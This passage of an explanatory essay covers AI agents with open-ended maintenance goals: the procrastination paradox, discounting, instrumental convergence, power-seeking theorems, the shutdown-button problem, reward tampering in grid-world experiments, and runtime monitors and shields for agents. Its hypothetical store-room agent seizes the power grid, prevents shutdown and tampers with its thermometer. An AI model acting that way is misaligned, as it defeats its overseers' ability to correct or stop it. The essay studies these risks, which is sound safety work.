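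The agent that Fallenstein and Soares study has a default action, and takes a different one only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. If the default is to press the button and the agent can't prove anything about its successor's reasoning, it presses the button rather than leaving that to its successor. But this inability to prove things about its successor also prevents the agent from approving harmless changes to its own program.

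A stricter test would solve this case. If the agent had to prove that waiting was strictly better before it could wait, it would press the button, because nothing is better than being sure that the button gets pressed. But the test wouldn't help if waiting saved even a penny.

Another remedy is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory, which the agent before it can trust. If the first agent starts seven levels up, the line can justify seven handovers. The eighth agent can't trust any successor, so it has to press the button itself. This is a serious drawback for an open-ended maintenance goal, because the eighth agent can't justify handing the room to anyone.

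*The Procrastination Paradox*, a 2013 technical note by Yudkowsky, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless sequences of theories. If each theory includes ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, meaning they are true only of number systems with extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. Such a theory can include, without contradiction, the statement that someone presses the button at some step n, but n is then one of the extra numbers, and no agent ever reaches that step.

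Circular trust can get a goal achieved if a proof leads the agent to act instead of excusing it from acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses a program that looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other player will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When the program plays against a copy of itself, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that both copies find the proof and cooperate if the limit is large enough. The agent with the button, in contrast, waits because it finds a proof.

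### Why "never let p fail" can be handed on

Now suppose each agent in the line keeps p true during its own step and hands over to a successor that does the same. Then p never fails, because any failure would have to happen during some agent's step, and every agent keeps p true during its step.

This is induction over time, which Lamport used for the message buffer. The agents still rely on their successors, but any breach of □p happens at a particular step, when some agent was in charge. By contrast, if nobody ever presses the button, the goal doesn't fail at any particular step, and every agent can still say it left the job to the next one.

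Each agent's promise has to cover the handover. An agent that keeps the room cold until the end of its shift but leaves an empty fuel tank has kept p true for its own step and made its successor's job impossible. The promise should therefore be "if I receive a state in the invariant set, I'll keep p true and hand over a state in that set". The first agent must also start in the set.

Computer scientists use similar arguments for parts that run side by side, and call them circular assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose one agent runs the compressor and another runs the power supply, which overheats unless the room is cold. They make these promises:

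- The compressor agent will keep the room cold at the next reading if the power has been on at every reading so far.
- The power agent will keep the power on at the next reading if the room has been cold at every reading so far.

If the room is cold and the power is on at the start, both stay that way forever. There can be no first reading where either promise fails, because all earlier readings would have been good, which would have required the agent responsible to keep its promise.

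Without the delay of one reading, the promises would be "cold now if the power is on now" and "power on now if the room is cold now", and a warm room without power would satisfy both.

The argument also fails for achievement goals. Suppose the compressor agent promises to cool the room eventually if the power eventually comes on, and the power agent promises to switch on the power eventually if the room eventually gets cold. Both can keep their promises by doing nothing.

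The difference also affects what agents can prove about one another. Suppose a computer can check whether p holds at any given step, and a successor wrongly proves that p will hold at every step (□p). Then p fails at some step, and the successor's theory can prove this too, by calculating what happens up to that step, so the theory is inconsistent. An agent can therefore trust its successor's proofs of □p as long as it knows that the successor's theory is consistent. Consistency isn't enough for proofs that p will eventually hold (◇p). If p never becomes true, there may be no finite calculation that shows this, so a consistent theory can wrongly prove ◇p.

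Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes an endless line of theories that need only this weaker kind of trust. All of them prove only true things, and each proves that the next is consistent. Theory number n consists of ordinary arithmetic plus one axiom:

if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then theory n + 1 is consistent

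For any particular n, a calculation in theory n can check the condition. If set theory is consistent, the condition is true, so theory n proves that theory n + 1 is consistent. It does this without proving that set theory is consistent, which it couldn't do.

An agent can therefore justify an unlimited number of handovers for a goal such as Fallenstein's example, "do not destroy the world". The argument requires that a finite calculation could settle whether the world has been destroyed by a given time. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* lists a "Consistency Waterfall" among the proposals that avoid the procrastination paradox, while "Marcello's Waterfall", in which the agent trusts its future self more fully, is subject to it.

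### When every delay pays

So far the agent has been indifferent between pressing now and pressing later. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example where waiting is better. An agent gets nothing until it first switches to a new action, and switching at step k earns a single reward of 1 − 1/k. The reward is like the saving from buying a new compressor whose price falls a little every day.

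Switching at step 10 earns 0.9, and switching at step 11 earns about 0.91. Whatever step the agent chooses, switching one step later earns more, but never switching earns nothing. So there is no best policy, although the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes.

The table shows what agents with different objectives would do.

| Objective | When the agent switches | Reward it receives |
|---|---|---|
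| Total reward over m steps | Step m | 1 − 1/m |
| The plan above as m tends to infinity | Never | 0 |
| Total over this step and the next, replanned each step | Never | 0 |
| Discounted total with γ = 0.9 | Step 4 | 0.75 |
| Discounted total with γ = 0.999 | Step 32 | 0.97 |
| Discounted total in which step k has weight 1/k² | Step 2 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the agent always plans to wait one step and then switch. At the next step, it makes the same plan again. Its horizon is finite but moves forward with each step.

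Hutter attributes the behaviour in the second row to "immortal agents are lazy", a phrase from his earlier work. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* illustrates it with an agent that earns holidays by working. After working √l days in a row, it can take l days off. If it lives for 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 off. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 days first. The longer the agent's lifetime, the longer the best plan puts off the holiday, so an immortal agent that follows the limit of these plans works forever.

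Unlike in the previous example, the agent here has excellent policies. It could work for 1 day and take 1 off, then work for 2 and take 4 off, then work for 3 and take 9 off, and so on. The share of days off would tend to 100%. But the limit of the best finite plans is not one of these excellent policies.

Learning agents can face a choice like the one in the table. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) analyses an agent that discovers the digits of a code one at a time and can always do better by finding more before it commits. No policy that stops exploring is optimal by the paper's criterion.

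Discounting makes the agent switch eventually, but when it switches depends on the designer's choice of γ. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that every discount introduces a time scale, and that letting γ tend to 1 brings back the problems of the infinite horizon. The weights 1/k² avoid fixing one time scale for the agent's whole life by giving it a horizon that grows with its age, but here the agent gets only half the possible reward with them.

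Discounting also fails to prevent endless delay if the reward from waiting grows faster than the discount shrinks it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a reservoir of utility that doubles at each step but needs a fixed amount of upkeep. With γ = 0.9, each step of waiting multiplies the reservoir's discounted value by 1.8. An agent that always finds waiting better will maintain the reservoir forever and never use it.

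If the rewards are bounded, discounting lets an agent hand a wider range of goals to a successor. Suppose a successor claims that one action has at least as high a discounted total reward as another. If the claim is false, a finite calculation can show this, because after enough steps the remaining rewards can't make up the difference. Fallenstein and Soares use this fact to apply the endless line of theories to discounted rewards, provided that a computer can calculate the expected reward for each step.

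For a maintenance goal, though, discounting changes what the agent is trying to do. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* mentions Fallenstein's suggestion to use only utility functions on which sufficiently late actions have little effect. A commenter on the post asks whether there is any time t such that it would be almost as good for a wonderful civilisation to last for t steps and then die as to last indefinitely. Under such a utility function, there must be such a time. Anyone who answers "no" has a reason to reject discounting, even though it would prevent the procrastination.

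### A repair that always belongs to the next shift

A maintenance goal that allows lapses contains an achievement goal for each lapse, which is to end it. If the goal is □◇p, where p means that the room is cool, and the room is now warm, each agent can leave the cooling to the next agent because no finite delay violates the goal. But if every agent does this, the room stays warm forever and the goal fails, even if earlier agents repaired earlier lapses.

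A deadline prevents agents from putting the goal off or handing it on forever. Suppose the room must be cold again within 60 minutes of the first warm reading, a repair takes 20 minutes, and a new agent takes over every 15 minutes. If the room gets warm at the start of a shift, someone has to begin the repair by minute 40. The first two agents can leave the repair to a successor, but the third, in charge from minute 30 to minute 45, can't, because waiting until the end of its shift would leave only 15 minutes for a 20-minute job.

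The agents can therefore promise to hand over either a cold room or a warm one with enough time left to cool it. This works like the promise about the fuel tank, with the time since the first warm reading included in the state. "Cold again within k steps" is a safety property, so Fallenstein's line of theories covers it too, though those theories don't in general cover □◇p.

Each agent has to pass on the time of that first warm reading. If each counted 60 minutes from the start of its own shift, none would reach the deadline, just as the agent with the two-step horizon never reached the step at which it planned to switch. For the language model, the note should therefore record when the lapse began, because "Fix the room within an hour" could otherwise start a new hour at every call.

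Deadlines have drawbacks too. The third agent can wait until minute 40 to start the repair, and if the repair then takes 25 minutes, the agent misses the deadline. A shorter deadline might rule out repairs that need a spare part, while a longer one leaves the stock warm for longer. An agent that cares only about the deadline has no reason to finish early, so the manager may want to add a small penalty for each minute the stock is warm.

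If nobody knows how long a repair should take, the manager can limit the number of delays instead. Suppose the agents may put off a repair five times in total. Each delay lowers a counter, and when it reaches zero the current agent must act. One reply to the reflective-oracle post makes the general point that the button gets pressed if the relation between agents and their successors is well-founded, which rules out endless chains. Alpern and Schneider used this kind of proof for liveness, and it works only if agents can't refill the counter. A goal that lasts indefinitely will need a new allowance for later lapses, so the program should reset the counter only when the room is cold. The limit still doesn't restrict how long each delay may last.

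### Lines that end without warning

In the same discussion, one reader finds the paradox hard to take seriously and asks whether infinite buck-passing could happen in real life. The reader later adds that it seems unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite decision problems. This objection is fair when the line has a known last agent, because that agent can't leave the button to anyone else and has to press it.

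But an agent with an indefinite goal usually doesn't know which agent will be last. If the manager scraps the system after three years, every agent up to then may have left the same repair to its successor, and the stock will have spoiled even though the line of agents was finite.

Uncertainty about the end can also discourage delay, if the agent takes it into account. If there is a 0.1% chance that no later agent will exist and phoning the engineer takes no effort, it is better to phone now. But if phoning tomorrow would take less effort than phoning now, the agent has to weigh that benefit against the risk and may still wait. This is discounting again, with the chance of shutdown determining the discount rate.

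Researchers still cite the Löbian obstacle in work on AI systems that modify themselves. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that no universal procedure can certify improvements, which doesn't rule out proofs about particular changes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes approximate trust in a successor over a bounded horizon. Such trust suits a repair whose deadline falls within the horizon. For □p, there must also be a condition on the state at the end of the horizon, as in receding-horizon control.

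Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, would require every change a system makes to itself to come with a proof, so that properties of the whole system can still be proved. For the store room, the proof could show that the new program never leaves the invariant set and accepts only changes that come with the same kind of proof.

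## Does an open-ended goal push a capable agent to extreme measures?

The agents that kept leaving a repair to their successors did too little, but an agent with an open-ended goal might also do too much. Even after the store-room agent has made a warm reading very unlikely, it could reduce the chance further by buying a second compressor, then a third, then a year's fuel, and then by making sure that nobody can switch it off. Many writers on AI safety worry that a capable agent would never have a reason to stop.

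### A small chance of failure always remains

Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar claim in 2014, writing that even an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π would often have reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources" (quoted in Gallow, *Instrumental Divergence*).

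The same reasoning applies to goals that look modest. In the talk transcript *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a magic broom that has to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so extra water doesn't in itself raise the score. But the broom picks actions by their expected score. If it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to become a little surer, perhaps by fetching more water in case there is a leak.

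For the store room, the argument goes like this:

1. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the room will get warm.
2. More fuel, spare parts, money and control over the building would lower that chance. So would stopping people from switching the agent off, if the room would get warm without it.
3. Nothing in the goal sets a level at which the chance is low enough.
4. An agent that cares only about lowering the chance therefore has a reason to take every such step, however small the improvement and whatever it costs anyone else.

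On the infinitary reading, the second step does not always hold. If some minimum hazard remains however much equipment the agent buys, the probability of □p is zero with one compressor or fifty, so an agent maximising that probability has no reason to buy a second. If the agent can reduce the hazard arbitrarily close to zero, it has to keep reducing it forever to give □p any chance. A haven such as the deep cellar would let the agent stop only if the agent were completely certain that the cellar was safe.

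### What a deadline changes

Suppose the risk of a breach is one in a million per minute and a second compressor would halve it. The last column shows the number of cold minutes before the first breach.

| Period | Chance of failure with one compressor | Chance of failure with two | Expected cold minutes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 minutes | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| 100,000 minutes | 9.5% | 4.9% | about 2,400 |
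| 1,000,000 minutes | 63% | 39% | about 155,000 |
| 10,000,000 minutes | 99.995% | 99.3% | about 987,000 |
| No end | 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Over 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours), the second compressor lowers the chance of failure by only 0.0005. With no end date, it doubles the expected time to failure, from one million minutes to two million.

A deadline also rules out measures that would take effect too late. The agent has no reason to build a power station that will open after the contract ends. But an agent that cares only about the chance of failure will buy the second compressor to cut that chance by 0.0005 as readily as to cut it by 0.5. The broom's task was limited too. A deadline affects such purchases only if the agent also weighs their costs, because a very small reduction may then not be worth the price.

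Extreme measures can also backfire, and this risk makes the deadline matter even to an agent that ignores costs. Suppose the agent could halve its hazard by taking over the local power grid, but with a 1% chance that people notice and switch it off at once, leaving the room to get warm. Taking over the grid lowers the chance of success over 1,000 minutes from 99.9% to just under 99%, but raises it over any period longer than about two weeks. If the agent instead maximises its expected time to failure with no end date, taking over the grid is worthwhile even with a 49% chance of getting caught.

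### Useful to have, but worth getting?

Sceptics mostly attack the fourth step, which assumes an agent that cares about a single number. Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth getting. A billion pounds might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws a similar distinction and stresses that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of all the others.

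This seems right about people. A caretaker who has to keep a building warm knows the boiler could fail, but he doesn't seize the gasworks, because he cares about other things and the remaining risk is too small to justify giving them up.

Whether an artificial agent would behave like the caretaker depends on what its designers put into its objective. The broom's score leaves out everything else its owner cares about, so it gives no weight to a flooded workshop or a death when it compares actions. The sceptics' argument is stronger for agents with many well-weighted goals, while Soares's is stronger for an agent that maximises a short formula. Much of the work on maintenance goals describes agents of this second kind.

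Gallow also considers an agent whose desires are chosen at random. Given any two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one. When it chooses among more options or makes a series of choices, it is somewhat more likely to pick actions that leave less to chance, to keep its current desires, and to pick actions that allow more choices later. None of these tendencies is the same as a tendency to stay alive. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing roulette leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

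The store-room agent, however, has a known goal rather than a random one. If the room depends on the agent, being switched off makes failure more likely. Gallow's results about random desires therefore do little to weaken the argument in this case, though his advice to examine the particular decision still holds. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a compatible view. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but says we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

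A more technical doubt applies especially well to maintenance goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and examines accounts based on probability. If promoting a goal means making it more likely, and some minimum hazard always remains, then a better compressor doesn't promote □p. To say that it serves the goal, we have to replace □p with something else, such as the expected time to failure.

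Researchers also disagree about whether an agent would resist a change of goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an agent could rationally let the manager replace "keep the room cold" with "sweep the floor". Gallow, by contrast, thinks keeping one's desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

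### Theorems about power

The best-known formal results come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper examines what the best policy does for most reward functions in Markov decision processes with finitely many states.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions and adjusted for the discount factor. The reward in the current state doesn't count, because the agent can't change it. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such reward. An agent that can choose which of two states to settle in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

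If reward is averaged over the long run, all that matters is where the agent ends up. Suppose the store-room agent can settle in any of four states, and "switched off" is one of them. If each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, being switched off is best for only a quarter of reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind for environments with certain symmetries, including many where people can shut the agent down.

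The tendency towards power also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state's reward, and in Turner and colleagues' main example the tendency then disappears when the rewards are independent and identically distributed. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that, for almost all reward functions, a result for average rewards also holds when γ is close enough to 1.

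These theorems describe optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave extending them to the policies that agents learn for later work. The theorems also count reward functions, while a designer picks just one. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to many theorems of this type.

Suppose an agent told to "keep the room cold" receives one unit of reward per cold step until the first breach, and maximises its long-run average reward. Being switched off wouldn't lower that average if the stock is in the deep cellar, which stays cold without the agent, but would reduce it to zero if the stock is in the store room in July. The agent's reason to avoid shutdown comes from the room's dependence on it, so the manager could remove much of that reason by installing an ordinary thermostat that takes over whenever the agent is off.

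### Thresholds, budgets and set points

A designer could instead specify how likely success has to be, such as a 99% chance of keeping the room cold for the next 30 days. Once the agent has a plan that good, it needs nothing more. But taking over the grid would also meet the threshold, so the agent could choose either plan. If ordinary measures give at most a 98% chance, meeting the threshold would require extreme ones. If the room has to stay cold forever, there may be no plan that meets any threshold above zero.

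Another approach is to penalize effort. Suppose the agent earns one unit for each cold minute until the first breach. The second compressor is then worth 0.25 units over 1,000 minutes and a million units with no end date. A one-time penalty of 500 units for adding it would deter the agent in the first case and hardly matter in the second. A per-minute penalty works better because it grows with the horizon. If having the second compressor lost the agent more than half a unit for every minute the room stayed cold, the agent would never add it, because a second compressor at best doubles the number of cold minutes.

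A fixed budget for electricity and a list of permitted actions are stricter. The agent may not break these limits however much it would gain, though it might find a loophole, such as getting another program to act for it. The MIRI transcript treats limits like these as open research problems, including "mild optimization" (not trying too hard), "conservatism" (avoiding absurd strategies), and "impact measures" (avoiding large unexpected consequences).

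Impact measures are hard to apply to maintenance goals because the designer has to choose a baseline to compare the result with. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, keeping a room cold in July counts as an impact. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people want, such as a lorry collecting the stock.

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, favours homeostatic objectives, which keep each quantity within a good range, as the body does with its temperature. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, repeats his argument that this lowers the stakes of each objective and reduces the incentive for extreme behaviour. If the score falls as the temperature moves away from 3 °C in either direction, the agent has no reason to freeze the stock. It can still take extreme measures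 to hold the room at 3 °C, just as the broom does with its bounded score. Giving electricity use and spending their own ranges helps discourage this, because a huge effort to control the temperature pushes them out of range and lowers the score.

A bounded reward can also distract an agent that is still learning. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used PPO to train agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents also earned reward for relieving three simulated needs, up to a total of 0.75 per episode. Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero, and calculated that the best policy uses it once or twice and still reaches the goal. But only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task with the action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In the store room, a similar action might be putting the thermometer in iced water.

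Every run learned the task when each use of the action carried a penalty of 0.1, but only 3 of 20 did when the penalty was 0.01. So the cap limits what an agent can gain from tampering, but in these experiments the penalty was what led the agents to learn the task.

### "Until I tell you to stop"

The manager might prefer to set no end date and keep the right to decide when the task ends. Suppose she says "keep the room cold until I tell you to stop", and would normally say stop after 100 days. The hazard is 1% a day.

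If the agent succeeds whenever no breach comes before the order to stop, its chance of success is 37%, or 99% if it can persuade her to give the order tomorrow. This is true with both "until" and "weak until", because the order ends the risk under either one.

If the agent instead earns one unit per cold day, it has the opposite incentive. It can expect about 63 units if she stops it after 100 days, and 99 if it prevents her from ever stopping it.

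Soares describes the same problem with a suspend button. If the broom scores 1 for a full cauldron while the button is off, and 1 for being suspended while the button is on, it will try to get the button into whichever state makes scoring easier. Adding a constant to one of the scores, so that the broom expects the same total either way, could fix this. The broom would then have no reason to press the button or prevent anyone else from pressing it. But it would also have no reason to keep the button working, so it would accept an upgrade that deleted it.

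Soares wanted a method that lets people switch the agent between its two objectives, gives the agent no incentive to control which one is active, and gives it an incentive to avoid disabling the switch by accident. At the time of the talk, he knew of no method that did all three.

### Language models that overshot

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how language models handle set points. It gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple text-based tasks. Each model did ten trials of 100 steps on each task. In the two homeostatic tasks, the model had to keep one or two quantities near their targets while random changes pushed them up or down. After each step, it saw the current values and its reward, which fell if a quantity went too far in either direction. The third task was to harvest a resource without exhausting it, and the fourth was to balance two kinds of harvest with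 diminishing returns.

Both models largely succeeded with one quantity but often failed with two. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then began adding 3 or 4 units to the second at almost every step and ended 227 above the target. In another, it added 15 units, then 20, then 25 and so on, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 at a time. It ended 10,978 above the target. In one trial of the balancing task, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its units evenly, but by step 11 it was putting all ten available units into the first objective. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint to balance the two objectives improved results considerably, though some trials still failed.

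Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to a runaway maximiser, but it is weak evidence for the argument about resources. If that argument is right, an agent will protect the condition too well. These models broke the condition and lost reward as a result, so they weren't maximising the objective they were given. They also had no way to gain resources for themselves, protect themselves or influence when the run ended.

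The paper offers several explanations without testing them. One is that the models copied their own recent actions. If so, the scheduled language model described earlier might do better with a note of the room's current state and the time of any breach than with a full list of its past actions.

The experiments are also small, and both models are now old. Some trials succeeded to the end, but the paper prints only selected trials, without total scores, so it doesn't show how common each failure was. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern, because the failures begin at different steps and affect different objectives.

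Newer agents can fail by neglect instead. *ReLiveGym* (2026), which tests agents over weeks of replayed events, describes a Claude Haiku agent that had to produce a daily digest. It worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks and then tried to deliver the remaining digests. That agent needed something to wake it up, and limits on effort would not have helped.

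## What can a monitor conclude while the agent is running?

A monitor is a program that reads an agent's trace one state at a time and reports what the trace so far shows about the goal. A monitor watching the agent that slept for three weeks could have raised an alarm after the first missing digest. Unlike the proofs that engineers make before deployment, a monitor needs no model of the agent or its surroundings, but it has only a finite trace to work from.

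### True, false or inconclusive

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a monitor three possible verdicts on an LTL formula:

- **True** if every infinite continuation of the trace so far satisfies the formula.
- **False** if no continuation satisfies it.
- **Inconclusive** if some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

They argue that allowing only two verdicts, true and false, would be misleading. One of their examples is a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. The program breaks this rule permanently if it starts a thread too early, and can no longer break it once initialisation has finished. Until one of these happens, the rule could still be either kept or broken. LTLf would count it as false during that time, so a monitor based on LTLf would raise an alarm about a program that had done nothing wrong.

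For the store room, where p means that the room is cold, the verdicts are:

| Goal | Possible verdicts | When the monitor can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| □p | Inconclusive, false | At the first warm reading |
| ◇p | Inconclusive, true | At the first cold reading |
| ◇□p | Inconclusive | Never |
| □◇p | Inconclusive | Never |
| □◇≤k p | Inconclusive, false | After k + 1 warm readings in a row |
| p now and for the next T steps | Inconclusive, false, true | At the first warm reading, or at step T if there is none |

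A monitor for □p (p always holds) can never report success, because p could still become false. A monitor for ◇□p (from some point on, p always holds) or □◇p (p holds infinitely often) can't report success or failure. After any log, the room could still turn warm forever, which would satisfy both goals, or cold forever, which would violate both.

The definition covers every continuation, including ones that the store room could never produce. The verdict on □p is therefore still "inconclusive" if the compressor has burnt out and the room is at 4.9 °C, or if an engineer has proved that the agent will keep the room cold forever. Repetition in the log doesn't show that the room will stay cold, because a monitor usually observes only some of the system's variables, as Bauer and colleagues point out. The room on the generator had the same temperature in every cycle, but the generator had less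 fuel each time.

To build a monitor, they start with two automata, one that accepts the traces satisfying the formula and one that accepts the traces violating it. In each automaton, they mark the states from which it could still accept some infinite trace. The monitor runs both automata on the readings. The verdict is "true" once the automaton for violations can no longer be in a marked state, and "false" once the automaton for satisfaction can no longer be in one. In the worst case the size of the monitor is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but a monitor for □p needs only two states, and the monitors in their tests had roughly as many states as the formulas had symbols.

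This construction always gives a verdict at the earliest possible step. Some other monitors evaluate a formula part by part, so how it is written can affect whether and when they detect a violation. For example, □(p or ○false) and □(p or ◇false) both mean the same as □p, because "false" is never true. Such a monitor would detect a warm reading one step late with the first formula and never with the second.

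### Goals that a monitor can't settle

Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no finite continuation of it would give a verdict of true or false. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly traces, so a verdict is always still possible. Every finite trace is ugly for ◇□p and □◇p. The formula □p is monitorable because a warm reading would prove it false, although a monitor can never confirm that an agent has satisfied it.

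All safety properties are monitorable, and so are goals like ◇p, whose success always shows up in finite time. With a safety property, an endless series of "inconclusive" verdicts means the agent has satisfied the goal. This isn't true of every monitorable goal. In an example adapted from Bauer and colleagues, the manager says "keep the room on the mains or the generator until the lorry comes, or keep it on the mains forever". The lorry's arrival would satisfy this goal, and a complete loss of power before then would violate it. If neither happens, the monitor reports "inconclusive" forever, even though staying on the mains forever satisfies the goal and staying on the generator forever violates it.

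*Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) describes a trade-off between what a monitor must guarantee and how many goals it can handle. Its strictest requirement is that the monitor correctly report every success and every failure. A monitor can do this for "cold for the next T steps", but not for □p. For □p, a monitor can meet a weaker requirement, which is to never give a wrong verdict and to catch either all failures or all successes.

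If each reading has only finitely many possible values, a goal meets the strict requirement only if every trace settles it within some fixed number of steps. Otherwise there would be unsettled traces of every length, and by König's lemma some infinite trace would never settle the goal, which would violate the requirement. According to Yang and colleagues' theorem, these are also the goals that an agent can reliably learn from a limited number of samples.

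Unmonitorable goals are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a published collection of software specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and could only report "inconclusive". A requirement such as "every request is eventually followed by an answer" is unmonitorable because a missing answer could still arrive. A deadline for each answer would make it monitorable.

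### Verdicts that say more than "inconclusive"

A manager who wants to know how things are going learns little from the verdict "inconclusive". In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart replace it with "possibly true" and "possibly false" (other papers use "presumably"). The verdict depends on whether the trace would satisfy the formula if it ended now, much as in LTLf. For example, □p is possibly true as long as p has held at every step, and ◇p is possibly false until p first holds.

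The verdict on □◇p is "possibly true" whenever the room is cold and "possibly false" whenever it is warm. This is close to the report required under the continuous-satisfaction reading, since the verdict returns to "possibly true" when a lapse ends. The verdict on □p stays "false" after the first lapse. The manager could run both monitors, the first to see whether the room is cold now and the second to see whether it has ever been warm.

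A monitor gives □p the verdict "possibly true" as long as p has held at every reading so far. The verdict is the same after one reading or a million, and with a new compressor or a failing one, so it doesn't indicate how probable □p is.

Robust LTL, which gives "always p" five truth values, can also make a monitor more informative. Each truth value is written as four bits. For "always cold", where p means "cold", the bits record in order whether □p, ◇□p, □◇p and ◇p are true. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor that reports each bit as 0, 1 or "?".

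| Readings so far | LTL monitor for □p | Robust LTL monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All cold | Inconclusive | ???1 |
| All warm | False | 0??? |
| Some cold, some warm | False | 0??1 |

They give the example of a drone that should stay stable throughout its mission but has a shaky take-off. An LTL monitor reports a violation and never changes its verdict. When the drone stabilises, a robust monitor can also report that the drone has partly satisfied the requirement. The two middle bits remain unknown because no finite trace can show whether there will be finitely or infinitely many lapses.

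Mascle and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment and found that every formula in it was monitorable under the robust semantics, compared with 56% under LTL. But this gain can be small for a particular goal. We can work out from their definitions that the first three bits of the robust value of □◇p all record whether □◇p is true, and the last records whether ◇p is true. After the first cold reading, the monitor reports ???1 and never changes its verdict again, so the manager learns only that the room has been cold at least once. Mascle and colleagues also show that some formulas are monitorable in LTL but not in robust LTL.

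### When the monitor can stop the agent

A monitor can also check each of the agent's actions in advance and stop the agent before a forbidden one. Fred Schneider, who had defined safety and liveness with Alpern, argued in 2000 that a monitor with no other power can enforce only safety properties.

To enforce a property, the monitor must stop every run that would violate it and leave alone every run that would comply. It has to stop a violating run at some finite point, using only the trace so far. If some continuation from that point would have complied, the monitor would also have stopped a compliant run. So every violating run must reach a point after which no continuation complies, which is the definition of a safety property. A run that violates ◇p never reaches such a point, because an agent that hasn't yet cooled the room might still do so.

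But the monitor can't enforce every safety property. To enforce a rule by stopping the agent, it has to be able to block whatever would break the rule. □p is a safety property, and the monitor can prevent the agent from switching the compressor off, but it can't prevent a heatwave.

Stopping the agent may cause the breach. If the monitor stops the store-room agent in July because the room has reached 4.9 °C, and the compressor is off at the time, the room will soon be above 5 °C. The agent's trace ends without a warm reading, so □p is satisfied under LTLf, but the stock still spoils. Stopping is a safe default for an agent that might send an improper refund, because a stopped agent sends no refunds. It is often unsafe for a maintenance agent, whose job is to prevent something bad that happens if nobody acts.

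A monitor that can change the agent's actions avoids this problem. The store room warms by at most 0.2 °C a minute, so the monitor can let the agent act freely below 4.8 °C and run the compressor itself at 4.8 °C or above. The room then stays cold even if the agent crashes, by the same argument as for the agent that runs the compressor from 4 °C. This guarantee depends on the same knowledge of the room as the earlier proofs. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a monitor a shield.

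A monitor that can add actions can also enforce some liveness properties. If the goal is that somebody eventually phones the engineer, the monitor can wait a day and then make the call itself. It still can't enforce the goal that the engineer eventually comes.

### Monitors for language-model agents

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language models that act by calling tools, such as a function that looks up an order. It presents Agent-C, which checks each call before it runs. Agent-C's rules can require one call to come before or after another, and can refer to a call's arguments, to earlier results and to the current state of the tools. For example, a rule can require a shop's agent to confirm a customer's identity before it looks up that customer's order.

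Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether the trace, with the proposed call added, could still be part of a compliant session. If it couldn't, Agent-C can have an open-weight model regenerate part of the call, but it has to request a new call from a commercial model.

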